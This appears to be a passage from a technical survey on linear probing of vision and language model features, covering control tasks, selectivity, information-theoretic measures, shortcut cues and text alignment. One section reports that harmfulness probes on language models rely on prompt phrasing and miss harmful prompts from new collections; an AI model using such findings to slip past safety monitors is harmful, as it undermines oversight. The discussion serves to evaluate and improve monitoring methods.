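The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The memorised tags carry over to the test sentences because the same words recur there. If photographs were labelled at random, memorising their labels would not help a probe label new photographs.

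The results below are for ELMo's first layer above the word vectors.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to a linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the small gain on the real task could easily come from memorising. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, didn't help, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did. Linear probes can also memorise a lot, since the linear probe reached 71.2% on meaningless labels. That is how much it could memorise when that was the only way to fit the labels, so it doesn't mean that 71.2 of the 97.2 points on the real task came from memorising.

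Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scores 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 97.2% on its first, but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do better on the first layer partly because the word's identity is easier to read there. This is plausible. The second layer's selectivity is higher only because the probe scores lower on the random tags (65.2% against 71.2%), which is evidence that word identity is less accessible in that layer, but not that parts of speech are more accessible.

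Measuring selectivity takes more data than measuring accuracy, because selectivity is the difference between two estimated scores. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the data requirements of probing* that the guaranteed limit on its sampling error is twice as large. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so the same guarantee takes about four times as many examples.

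Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a look-up table that returns whatever tag the word had in training. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to build one for whole sentences. It is also unclear how to build one for photographs, which have no equivalent of a word that recurs in new sentences. The untrained network is therefore the main baseline for image encoders.

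### When the two baselines disagree

Li and colleagues tested a method called probing via prompting, which ranked best of three probes by the untrained baseline but worst by selectivity. For part-of-speech tagging, they trained 200 extra vectors, called a prefix, that go in front of the input and steer the frozen GPT-2 towards producing the right label, with no classifier on top of the network. The other two probes were a linear probe and one with hidden layers.

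| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Non-linear | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

On the untrained network, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn the least by itself. But on the trained network, it scores highest on random tags and has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80 compared with 40.81 for the linear probe.

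Accuracy on control tasks depends on the network as well as the probe. With prompting, it drops from 74.48% for pretrained GPT-2 to 7.66% for an untrained GPT-2. This refutes Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe itself can learn the random labels. Control tasks give each word a random label, so a network that makes word identity easy to read also makes the task easier. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the features.

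Li and colleagues still conclude that prompting is the more selective method. This is harder to accept, because a prefix steers the network's own computation, and a random network may have nothing useful to steer. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that noise in the random network hinders learning. A method that can't work on a random network will always look good compared with that baseline. On the trained GPT-2, the prefix learned arbitrary tags for about three quarters of the words in the test text. Some of its 94.28% accuracy on the real tags could therefore come from learning each word's usual tag from the labels, and only the control task reveals this possibility.

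### Can an encoder add information?

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection to the question of whether the features contain the answer or the probe has learned it. They define what a probe should measure as the mutual information between the label T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and can compute anything from it.

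By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, computing something from an input can't increase the information about a label. So for an encoder f, input X and label T, I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X), where I is mutual information. If f never gives two inputs the same output, it has an inverse, and applying the theorem to the inverse gives I(T; X) ≤ I(T; f(X)), so the two quantities are equal. Under this assumption, BERT's features contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence does.

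This proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained network. It applies approximately to image encoders too. A vector of 1,024 numbers at ordinary computer precision can't distinguish all possible images, but two different photographs will almost never get exactly the same vector. So the first of the five claims that people base on probe scores, that the features contain the information, is nearly trivial. It is usually true of the raw pixels as well.

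Pimentel and colleagues draw a practical conclusion. A probe's average loss can never be lower than H(T | R), except by chance in a finite test set, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss)

and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Someone who wants to estimate the information should use the best probe available, however complex. From this point of view there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the features encoding it.

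Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the difference is real, because the loss has two parts that depend on the features:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities q are from the true probabilities p given the features. A low loss can mean that the features are informative or that the probe approximates p well. By Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, I(T; R) is the same for any two encoders that always map different inputs to different features. If the same kind of probe gets a lower loss on one of them, the difference must come entirely from the KL term. The comparison then shows how easily that kind of probe can extract the answer from each set of features.

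Pimentel and colleagues found similar evidence in their own experiments, which compared BERT's features with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, probes reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT did the same as fastText or worse. In theory, it can't do worse, because BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. In practice, a probe with limited training data can't learn that conversion. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction precisely.

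They also proposed subtracting a baseline of this kind, with altered features, in place of control tasks. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two corrections are nearly equivalent, and Belinkov's review repeats this as both a theoretical and an empirical finding. The empirical evidence is weak, because across more than 10,000 probe settings the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gives correlations just as low. The low correlations could equally mean that none of these criteria is a reliable way to choose a probe.

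### Usable information

Alain and Bengio had already noticed in 2016 that information in the ordinary sense does not capture what networks do. They printed a photograph of a lion next to the same photograph written as hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person reading it could not quickly tell that it shows a lion.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put this into a definition. They first fix a family V of predictors that the user can apply, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from having the input:

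H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but almost none of it is usable until someone decrypts it. In the earlier example with a and b, the two inputs determine the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the linear probe with the lowest loss always gives both labels a probability of 50%, so the usable information is 0. The two ReLU units raise the usable information to 1 bit without adding any information about the label.

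Unlike accuracy, usable information accounts for the probe's confidence and how common each label is. In Li and colleagues' test of whether two expressions refer to the same thing, always giving the more common answer is right 78.33% of the time. All three probes scored exactly that on the untrained GPT-2, but a predictor that gives the same answer to every input has extracted no usable information. For linear regression, usable information is the share of variance explained, scaled by the total variance, so the geography probes' scores were already a version of it.

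The definition allows unlimited labels for finding the best predictor in V, which seriously limits its use for anyone with few labels. For instance, the encoder that gives each image its own coordinate would have the maximum possible usable information for linear probes. Xu and colleagues' guarantee for estimates from finite data depends on V not being too flexible for the sample size.

An untrained network can also create usable information, as the ReLU example shows, so the measure needs a baseline. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that counts only the usable information a representation provides beyond what another variable provides. Using the untrained network's features as that variable would measure how much the trained features add.

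### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to learn the labels from the features. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the features of n examples, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are K classes and she doesn't use the features, she needs n log₂ K bits. If both have a probe that predicts the labels well, she needs only −log₂ p(y | x) bits per label. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total also has to include the bits it takes to give him one.

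The online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on them, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of the next block | their features)

where pᵢ is the probe after i blocks. Suppose there are 1,024 yes-or-no labels. With encoder A, a probe trained on the first 64 labels gives every later label a probability of 0.97, which costs 0.044 bits per label. With encoder B, the probe is no better than guessing until it has 512 labels, and then does equally well. The final probes are equally good, but A's labels take about 106 bits and B's about 535.

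The variational code sends a description of the probe itself:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over θ from β of Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights θ that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the length of the probe's description, which is small when simple, imprecise weights are enough to predict the labels.

Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech control task with a non-linear probe. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). This makes sense because a word's random tag is always the same, while its real tag can depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). But the real tags had a shorter description length, at 163 kilobits with the variational code, compared with 267 for the random tags and about 5,100 without compression.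 The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, it kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracies of ELMo's two upper layers were so close that their order changed with the random seed, but the code for the real tags was consistently shorter on the first layer. With the online code, it took 96 kilobits on the first layer and 115 on the second. This agrees with the original accuracy ranking and is another reason to doubt that the second layer's higher selectivity means it represents parts of speech better.

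Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. These are the results for the first layer above the word vectors, with the online code:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
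| Type of named entity | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |
| Role in relation to the verb | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 |

For parts of speech, a gap of only 2.1 points in accuracy corresponds to a code that is 53% longer. But a short code doesn't prove learning by itself, because the random layers cut the part-of-speech code from 462 kilobits with word vectors alone to 294 just by mixing in the neighbouring words.

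### What a well-controlled score establishes

If the same kind of linear probe, trained with the same labels, is clearly more accurate on a trained network than on many untrained copies, training has made the property easier to extract linearly. The probe may still rely on a surface cue that happens to correlate with the label, and the network may not use what the probe extracts.

The baseline also needs error bars. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, corrected probe scores for surface differences between two sets of text. The only significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 when the analysis included the uncertainty in that correction.

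On ImageNet, the same linear probe scores 27.5 points higher on BEiTv2 than on SimMIM. The two encoders share an architecture, so the difference must come from their training. This is strong evidence that training matters, even without a separate untrained baseline.

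## Whether the probe has found the concept named by its labels

A linear probe trained to detect boats may detect water instead. If every boat in the training set is on water and no other photograph shows water, then "boat or no boat" and "water or no water" produce the same labels, so training the probe gives the same weights under either name. Held-out accuracy won't reveal this if the held-out photographs follow the same pattern. Comparisons with untrained networks and random-label controls won't either, because the probe has still found a real feature that self-supervised training made easier to extract.

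The cue doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a probe has to tell boats from cars using two features. The first responds to the object, but noisily. It averages +1 for boats and −1 for cars, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is +1 on water and −1 on a road, and 95% of boats are on water and 95% of cars on roads. If boats and cars are equally common and the features are otherwise unrelated, the best classifier predicts "boat" whenever

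2 × (object feature) + 2.9 ×

is above zero, where 2.9 is the natural logarithm of 95/5. This classifier is right 96% of the time. But a typical boat on a road scores 2 − 2.9, so the prediction is "car". With random backgrounds, accuracy falls to 66%, whereas a probe that used only the object feature would get 84% on any background. The features contain more information about the object than the 66% suggests, but the training labels gave the background too much weight.

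Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurately a probe can detect a concept without training on any examples of it. They probed a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's labels, for 148 kinds of object. To detect horses, for example, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that this probe had wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to tell these from other horse-free images. Over all 148 objects, the second kind of probe averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the object, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind and 50% for guessing.

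Much of the 81% may still come from relevant cues. For example, a probe may wrongly flag a cow as a horse because of its legs and fur, which are also part of what makes a horse recognisable. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found clear shortcuts, such as probes for "building" that often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. All 148 ordinary probes fitted their 100 training images perfectly, so training error could not favour probes that used the object over probes that used its surroundings. Probes on self-supervised features can learn shortcuts in the same way, because the problem lies in the probe's training data.

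### Putting objects on other backgrounds

The most direct test is to change the suspected cue and leave the object alone. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) does this with ImageNet-9, a dataset that sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog and vehicle. The researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The background comes from a randomly chosen class in the "Mixed-Rand" version and from the object's own class in "Mixed-Same". Cutting and pasting leaves artefacts in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures reliance on backgrounds better than the drop in accuracy from the original photographs does.

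Backgrounds are a strong cue in this dataset. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and the networks reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

*LeVLJEPA* applies the test to linear probes on three encoders with the same architecture, trained on the same 92 million captioned images but with different objectives. One used InfoNCE, the contrastive loss behind CLIP, another used SigLIP's loss, and the third used LeVLJEPA's own method, which predicts text features from image features and image features from text features. The nine-class probes were trained only on original photographs.

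| Encoder | ImageNet probe | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 65.42 | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 65.75 | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 66.34 | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 11.06 |

All three probes lose 17 to 19 points between the original photographs and random backgrounds. About a third of the loss appears on Mixed-Same, where the background still suits the object. The other 11 or 12 points, the background gap, come from misleading backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* concludes that its encoder is the least sensitive to backgrounds because its accuracy drops least from the original photographs. But its background gap is slightly larger than SigLIP's, and with 4,050 test images a difference of 0.2 points is well within the noise. The evidence that its features focus more on objects is therefore weak.

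Accuracy of nearly 80% on random backgrounds is good evidence that these probes rely mostly on the foreground, but it doesn't show whether they use its shape, fur texture, colour or some other property. As the boat example illustrates, the drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the features lack the information. Training a new probe on images with random backgrounds could test this. Xiao and colleagues trained whole networks on such images, and accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by 17.3 points.

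All three of these encoders learned partly from captions. *A²* (2026), a paper on how well vision transformers of different sizes locate objects, includes a harsher test of DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In the classifier's training images, every cat was indoors and every dog was outdoors, and the test images reversed this. A classifier that used only the setting would score 0%. On frozen DINOv2 features, accuracy was 59.8% with the smallest encoder, 80.0% with one of 300 million parameters, and 78.6% with the largest. The training labels fitted "indoors" exactly as well as "cat", so the preference for the animal must have come from the features. In the larger encoders, the difference between cats and dogs was apparently more prominent than that between indoors and outdoors.

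### Changing the dataset

Often nobody knows which cue to change. The probe can then be tested on data from another source, where many incidental cues will differ at once. Siméoni and colleagues did this with probes trained on ImageNet. DINOv3 and the largest DINOv2 are only about a point apart on ImageNet itself, but DINOv3 leads by 10 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes, and by 13 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

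Whether a probe transfers depends on whether the concept has the same direction in both settings. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works this out for a probe that learns to tell squares from circles on red shapes and then has to do it on blue ones. Let u_red be the mean feature vector of red squares minus that of red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue shapes. The probe points along u_red. Measured in that direction, the means of the blue squares and blue circles are

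(u_red / |u_red|) · u_blue = α |u_blue|

apart, where α is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. If α is 1, the shape direction is the same for both colours. If α is 0, the probe can't separate the blue shapes at all, even though a probe trained on blue shapes might separate them perfectly. If α is negative, the probe gets them the wrong way round.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested whether linear probes on DINOv3 features transfer between visual styles. They drew cartoon scenes with four people and two animals in two styles, and trained probes to predict each figure's position. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions within one style and 0.65 on the other style, where an untrained network reached 0.23. So the position directions are partly shared between the styles. But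 correlation ignores errors of scale, which were large. Even with the predictions rescaled using half of the new images, the probes explained only 16% of the variance in position when transferred from one style to the other, and 31% when transferred the opposite way.

Harmfulness probes on language models fail much more badly. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. For Gemma-3-4b, the harmless prompts came from one collection, Alpaca, and the harmful ones from another, BeaverTailsEval. The probe was 99.6% accurate on held-out prompts from these two sources. It detected 29.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 34.2% of those in AdvBench, two new collections that contain only harmful prompts. It also wrongly flagged 15.4% of the harmless prompts in a third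 new collection, so on the new collections it flagged harmful prompts only about twice as often as harmless ones.

Some of this failure could come from the probe's threshold. If harmful prompts still tend to score higher than harmless ones, resetting the threshold with a few labelled examples would recover some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy at a fixed threshold doesn't show whether the threshold is wrong or the direction is useless.

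Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases and use no language model. On the original collections, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, so wording alone is enough for high accuracy on those collections. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on wording, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

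To test this directly, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For this test, they trained the Gemma probe on AdvBench and Alpaca. Its accuracy was 99.0% on ordinary test prompts, but it flagged about three quarters of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the altered prompts, the probe correctly classified 82.7% of them as harmless. Some of the altered prompts are in odd English, which might also confuse a probe, but the improvement after rephrasing is strong evidence that the probe relied on phrasing.

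When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma whether each prompt was harmful, it correctly identified 98.5% of HarmBench and 99.2% of AdvBench. The model can evidently recognize harmfulness, but the probe didn't detect it. The relevant information may not be present at the last token of the prompt until the model is asked about it. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. That conclusion is too strong, because their harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so the labels also indicated the source. Training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same phrasing would make that shortcut useless.

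If a probe did well on several independently collected datasets, and clearly beat a classifier based on word counts on them, that would be much better evidence that it detects harmfulness. Even then, the datasets could share a cue that word counts don't capture, such as a typical sentence structure.

### Predicting features from concepts

A probe can find the right concept in a direction that accounts for very little of the variance in the features. In the earlier example with a brightness spread of 1,000, the cat-or-dog feature was enough for a perfect linear probe but accounted for only about a millionth of the variance. Reverse probing measures this share by predicting the features from the labels.

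Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Run ImageNet's photographs through a frozen encoder and sort the features into 1,000 clusters with k-means. This is the "quantising".
2. Describe each photograph by a list of concepts that are present or absent. These include its ImageNet label, and also objects, scenes, materials and textures detected by other, supervised networks.
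3. Train a linear classifier to predict a photograph's cluster from its list of concepts.
4. On held-out photographs, estimate how much the concepts reduce the uncertainty about the cluster.

This reduction is the mutual information between clusters and concepts. As with ordinary probes, the classifier's average loss is used to estimate the remaining uncertainty, so the mutual information estimate tends to be too low. A high value means the encoder groups photographs in ways the listed concepts can describe.

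Reverse probing can also detect combinations of concepts that ordinary probes for the separate concepts would miss. Suppose the features form four tight clusters, with red squares at the top left, blue squares at the top right, blue circles at the bottom left and red circles at the bottom right. A horizontal line separates squares from circles, but no straight line separates red from blue. The linear probe for colour with the lowest loss does no better than guessing. The reverse probe has no such difficulty. If colour and shape are each coded as +1 or −1, it can give every cluster the score

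s × (image's colour × cluster's colour + image's shape × cluster's shape).

The correct cluster scores 2s, and the others score 0 or −2s. When s is large, the classifier gives the correct cluster a probability close to 1. In the same way, an encoder might group red apples together without having a general direction for "red". An ordinary probe could be trained to detect "red apple" as its own class, but there are far too many such combinations to label, and most are too rare to provide enough training examples.

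Laina and colleagues found two clusters in the encoder MoCo-v2 that both matched the ImageNet label "French horn". The reverse probe confused them until its list of concepts included people, which suggests that the clusters differ in whether a player is present.

The scores correlate strongly with linear probe accuracy overall, but the order of the best encoders changes. The six encoders below are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's photographs without labels, but for different numbers of epochs. The reverse score is normalised, and a supervised ResNet-50 gets 83.20.

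| Encoder | Linear probe accuracy | Reverse probing score |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.3 | 68.73 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 68.79 |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 71.45 |
| OBoW | 73.8 | 71.50 |
| SeLa-v2 | 71.8 | 70.04 |
| MoCHi | 69.2 | 69.00 |

DINO and SwAV have the highest linear probe accuracy but the lowest reverse scores. MoCHi's linear probe accuracy is 6 points lower than theirs, but its reverse score is slightly higher. With a vision transformer, however, DINO beats MoCo-v3 on both measures, so its low reverse score doesn't mean it is a worse training method for interpretable features in general.

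The concepts that improve the prediction also show what the clusters represent. For MoCo-v1, an early contrastive encoder, adding scene labels to the ImageNet labels raised the score from 47.7 to 50.6. For MoCo-v3, adding them raised the score only from 67.7 to 68.0. MoCo-v3's clusters match the ImageNet labels much more closely, although the encoder never trained on those labels.

Kutluozen and colleagues predict the features directly, without clustering. In their cartoon scenes, DINOv3's features explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the features, compared with 2% for an untrained network. The positions consist of twelve coordinates, so they can explain at most the variance in the twelve directions where the features vary most. In one of the two styles, this maximum was 61% of the total variance, and the positions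 explained about a third of that maximum for DINOv3. The features of larger DINOv3 models predicted positions better, but positions explained less of the variance in those features, 17% in the largest model compared with 26% in the smallest.

A low reverse score doesn't show that a probe found the wrong concept, because a general-purpose encoder has to represent many things, and any one of them may account for only a small share of the variance in its features. A high score shows that the concepts describe a large part of how the features vary, but not whether the features encode those concepts or things correlated with them. If boats are always on water, the label "boat" will predict a cluster of water scenes very well.

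### Classes left out of training

A readout that has learned something general should also work on classes that it never trained on. The benchmark ImageNet-CoG, which Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, is a partial test of this. It takes 5,000 further classes from the full ImageNet collection and sorts them into five levels by their distance in meaning from the usual thousand. The distance comes from WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts drawn up by linguists. The similarity of two concepts is

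2 × IC(their closest shared ancestor) / (IC(first) + IC(second))

where IC(c) = −log p(c), and p(c) is the share of all concepts that fall under c. Two breeds of cat share a narrow ancestor and score close to 1. Two concepts whose only shared ancestor is "entity", which covers everything, score 0. Each new class is ranked by its similarity to the nearest of the usual thousand.

The encoder wasn't trained on the classes in this benchmark, but the linear classifiers were. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a new one for each level on up to 1.1 million labelled images. A good result shows that the features can separate new classes when labels are available. It doesn't show that a direction learned for one class is useful for another.

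ResNet-50s trained with DINO, SwAV, BYOL and two other self-supervised methods beat a supervised ResNet-50 on all five levels, and self-supervised models generally did better relative to the supervised one as the classes became more distant. This is good evidence that their features aren't specific to ImageNet's list of categories. All 31 models in the study became less accurate as distance increased. Their features may suit familiar classes best, but the distant classes may also be harder, since CLIP, which didn't train specifically on ImageNet's thousand classes, declined as well.

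Accuracy on the classes a network was trained on can be a poor guide to its performance on new ones. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes supervised networks that all scored between 88% and 95% on their ten training classes. Within this range, accuracy only weakly predicted how well linear probes on the networks' features did on other classes.

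A stricter test gives the readout no labels for the new classes, as in the segmentation test with 15 held-out categories by Araslanov and colleagues. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, ran a test of this kind on a language model. They trained a matrix W as the readout, using only the model's activations for the class names. For a class name with activation vector h, training pushed W h towards that name's original vector and away from those of the other names. To classify a text, they multiplied its activations by W and picked the class name that matched best.

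For the months of the year, Saurez and colleagues trained W on the six odd-numbered months and then applied it to the other six. In two-dimensional plots, examples of each held-out month clustered around the vector for that month's name. They take this as evidence that W learned a structure common to all months instead of memorising the six it was trained on.

The plots come without an accuracy figure, and the even-numbered months might have separated just as well without W. In the same paper's main experiments, matching text to class names worked well without any training. With the best single attention head of LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on animals was 84.2% without training and 94.3% after training W. For countries, training W lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 79.6%. Comparing the held-out months with and without W would show whether the readout generalised or the model's own features already separated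 the months.

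## Turning frozen features into a zero-shot classifier with text

A linear probe needs labelled photographs of collies to learn to recognise them. Zero-shot classification uses the word "collie" instead, but an encoder trained only on images normally has no way to use the word. The encoder might turn a photograph into 1,024 numbers, and a language model might turn "a photo of a collie" into another 1,024. The cosine between the two vectors would not show whether the photograph matches the text, because neither model's training connected its directions to the other's.

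Image-only training also leaves the directions of the feature vectors arbitrary. A contrastive loss between images depends only on the angles between their vectors. Rotating all the vectors together would leave the loss unchanged, and a linear probe trained on them would work just as well, but each photograph's cosine with a fixed text vector would change. Aligning the image vectors with a given language model's text vectors therefore requires another source of information. This is usually a set of captioned images, although some methods try to match the two spaces by their internal structure, without image-caption pairs.

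### Words inside photographs

Photographs sometimes contain writing, so an encoder can encounter words without receiving a caption. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders learn anything from this. They printed 200 ImageNet class names, such as "tiger", onto 96 background photographs and ran the images through each encoder. From each output they subtracted the output for the same background printed with the word's letters scrambled. To get a direction for each word, they averaged its differences and subtracted the mean over all 200 words. They also computed a direction for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by averaging the features of about 50 photographs of the class and subtracting the mean over all classes.

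Gjølbye and colleagues found that in DINOv3-H, the second-largest DINOv3 model they tested, the class direction closest to a word's direction was the correct one for more than half of the names. The correct class was among the ten closest for 64.5% of names, compared with 1% for guessing. CLIP, which was trained with captions, reached 85.5%. The 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 reached only 32.5%, although DINOv3-H was trained to imitate it, and they can't explain the difference. DINOv2, MAE and the billion-parameter encoder Web-DINO did no better than an untrained network.

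DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts. The encoder may have learned from words that appeared next to the things they name, or from words that appeared together in one picture. The result isn't yet a zero-shot classifier, because the class directions are averages over photographs that people had already sorted by label, and the test doesn't measure accuracy on single photographs. But it does mean that an encoder trained without captions may still have some connection to words.

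### Learning from captions

The usual way to connect an image encoder to text is to train on captioned images. If the image encoder stays frozen, the procedure is called locked-image tuning, or LiT:

1. Take a batch of B images with their captions.
2. Run each image through the frozen encoder and scale the result to length one. This gives the vectors v₁ to v_B.
3. Run each caption through a text encoder that outputs vectors with the same number of dimensions, and scale these to length one too. This gives u₁ to u_B.
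4. Compute the cosine cᵢⱼ = vᵢ · uⱼ for every image i and every caption j.
5. Adjust the text encoder to raise the cosines of the true pairs relative to the others, and repeat with a new batch.

The loss that does this is CLIP's InfoNCE:

loss = −(1/2B) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(s·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·cᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(s·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·cⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all B captions, and the second contains the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The scaling factor s controls how strongly differences in cosine affect these probabilities. If s is 10 and an image has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the only other caption in the batch, the probability of picking the right caption is 88%.

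The first half of this loss is a linear probe's loss with captions as the classes. The text vectors take the place of the rows of W, and the gradient for uⱼ has the familiar form

s · (pᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ) · vᵢ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability given to caption j for image i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the true caption and 0 otherwise. (This leaves out the effect of scaling u to length one.) Each step moves a caption's vector towards its own image and away from the others. A probe stores each row separately, whereas here all the rows come from one text encoder. Thousands of captions that mention collies therefore push the encoder towards a similar output whenever the word occurs, including in phrases that were never captions.

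As with CLIP, the encoded class names then serve as the rows of W. The resulting classifier has the same form as a linear probe, but it has no biases and its rows all have the same length. Its weights come from a text encoder that learned from captions on many subjects, rather than from labelled examples of these classes.

CLIP trains its image and text encoders together with the same contrastive loss, so captions also shape its image features. In locked-image tuning, the image encoder is frozen and captions can't change its features, which makes it a much better test of what the encoder learned from image-only training.

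### Four frozen encoders with the same captions

In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) applied locked-image tuning to four self-supervised encoders. Each run lasted 50,000 steps and used captioned images from the web. The table compares the resulting zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with published linear probe scores for encoders of the same size. The probe scores for MAE and DINOv2 come from *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, I-JEPA's from Assran and colleagues, and DINO's from Caron and colleagues.

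| Frozen encoder | Size | Linear probe | Zero-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-L | 75.5 | 52.3 | 23.2 |
| I-JEPA | ViT-H/14 | 79.3 | 67.7 | 11.6 |
| DINO | ViT-B/8 | 80.1 | 71.3 | 8.8 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L/14 | 85.4 | 78.8 | 6.6 |

The sizes match within each row, except that Jose and colleagues list MAE with 14-pixel patches, while the public ViT-L version uses 16-pixel patches. The sizes differ a lot between rows, though, and the smallest encoder, DINO, has the second-best zero-shot score.

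The models rank in the same order on both measures, but their probe scores span about 10 points and their zero-shot scores span more than 26. The probes followed different recipes, so a difference of a point or two between gaps means little. MAE's gap is twice the next largest, which differences in recipe can't easily explain.

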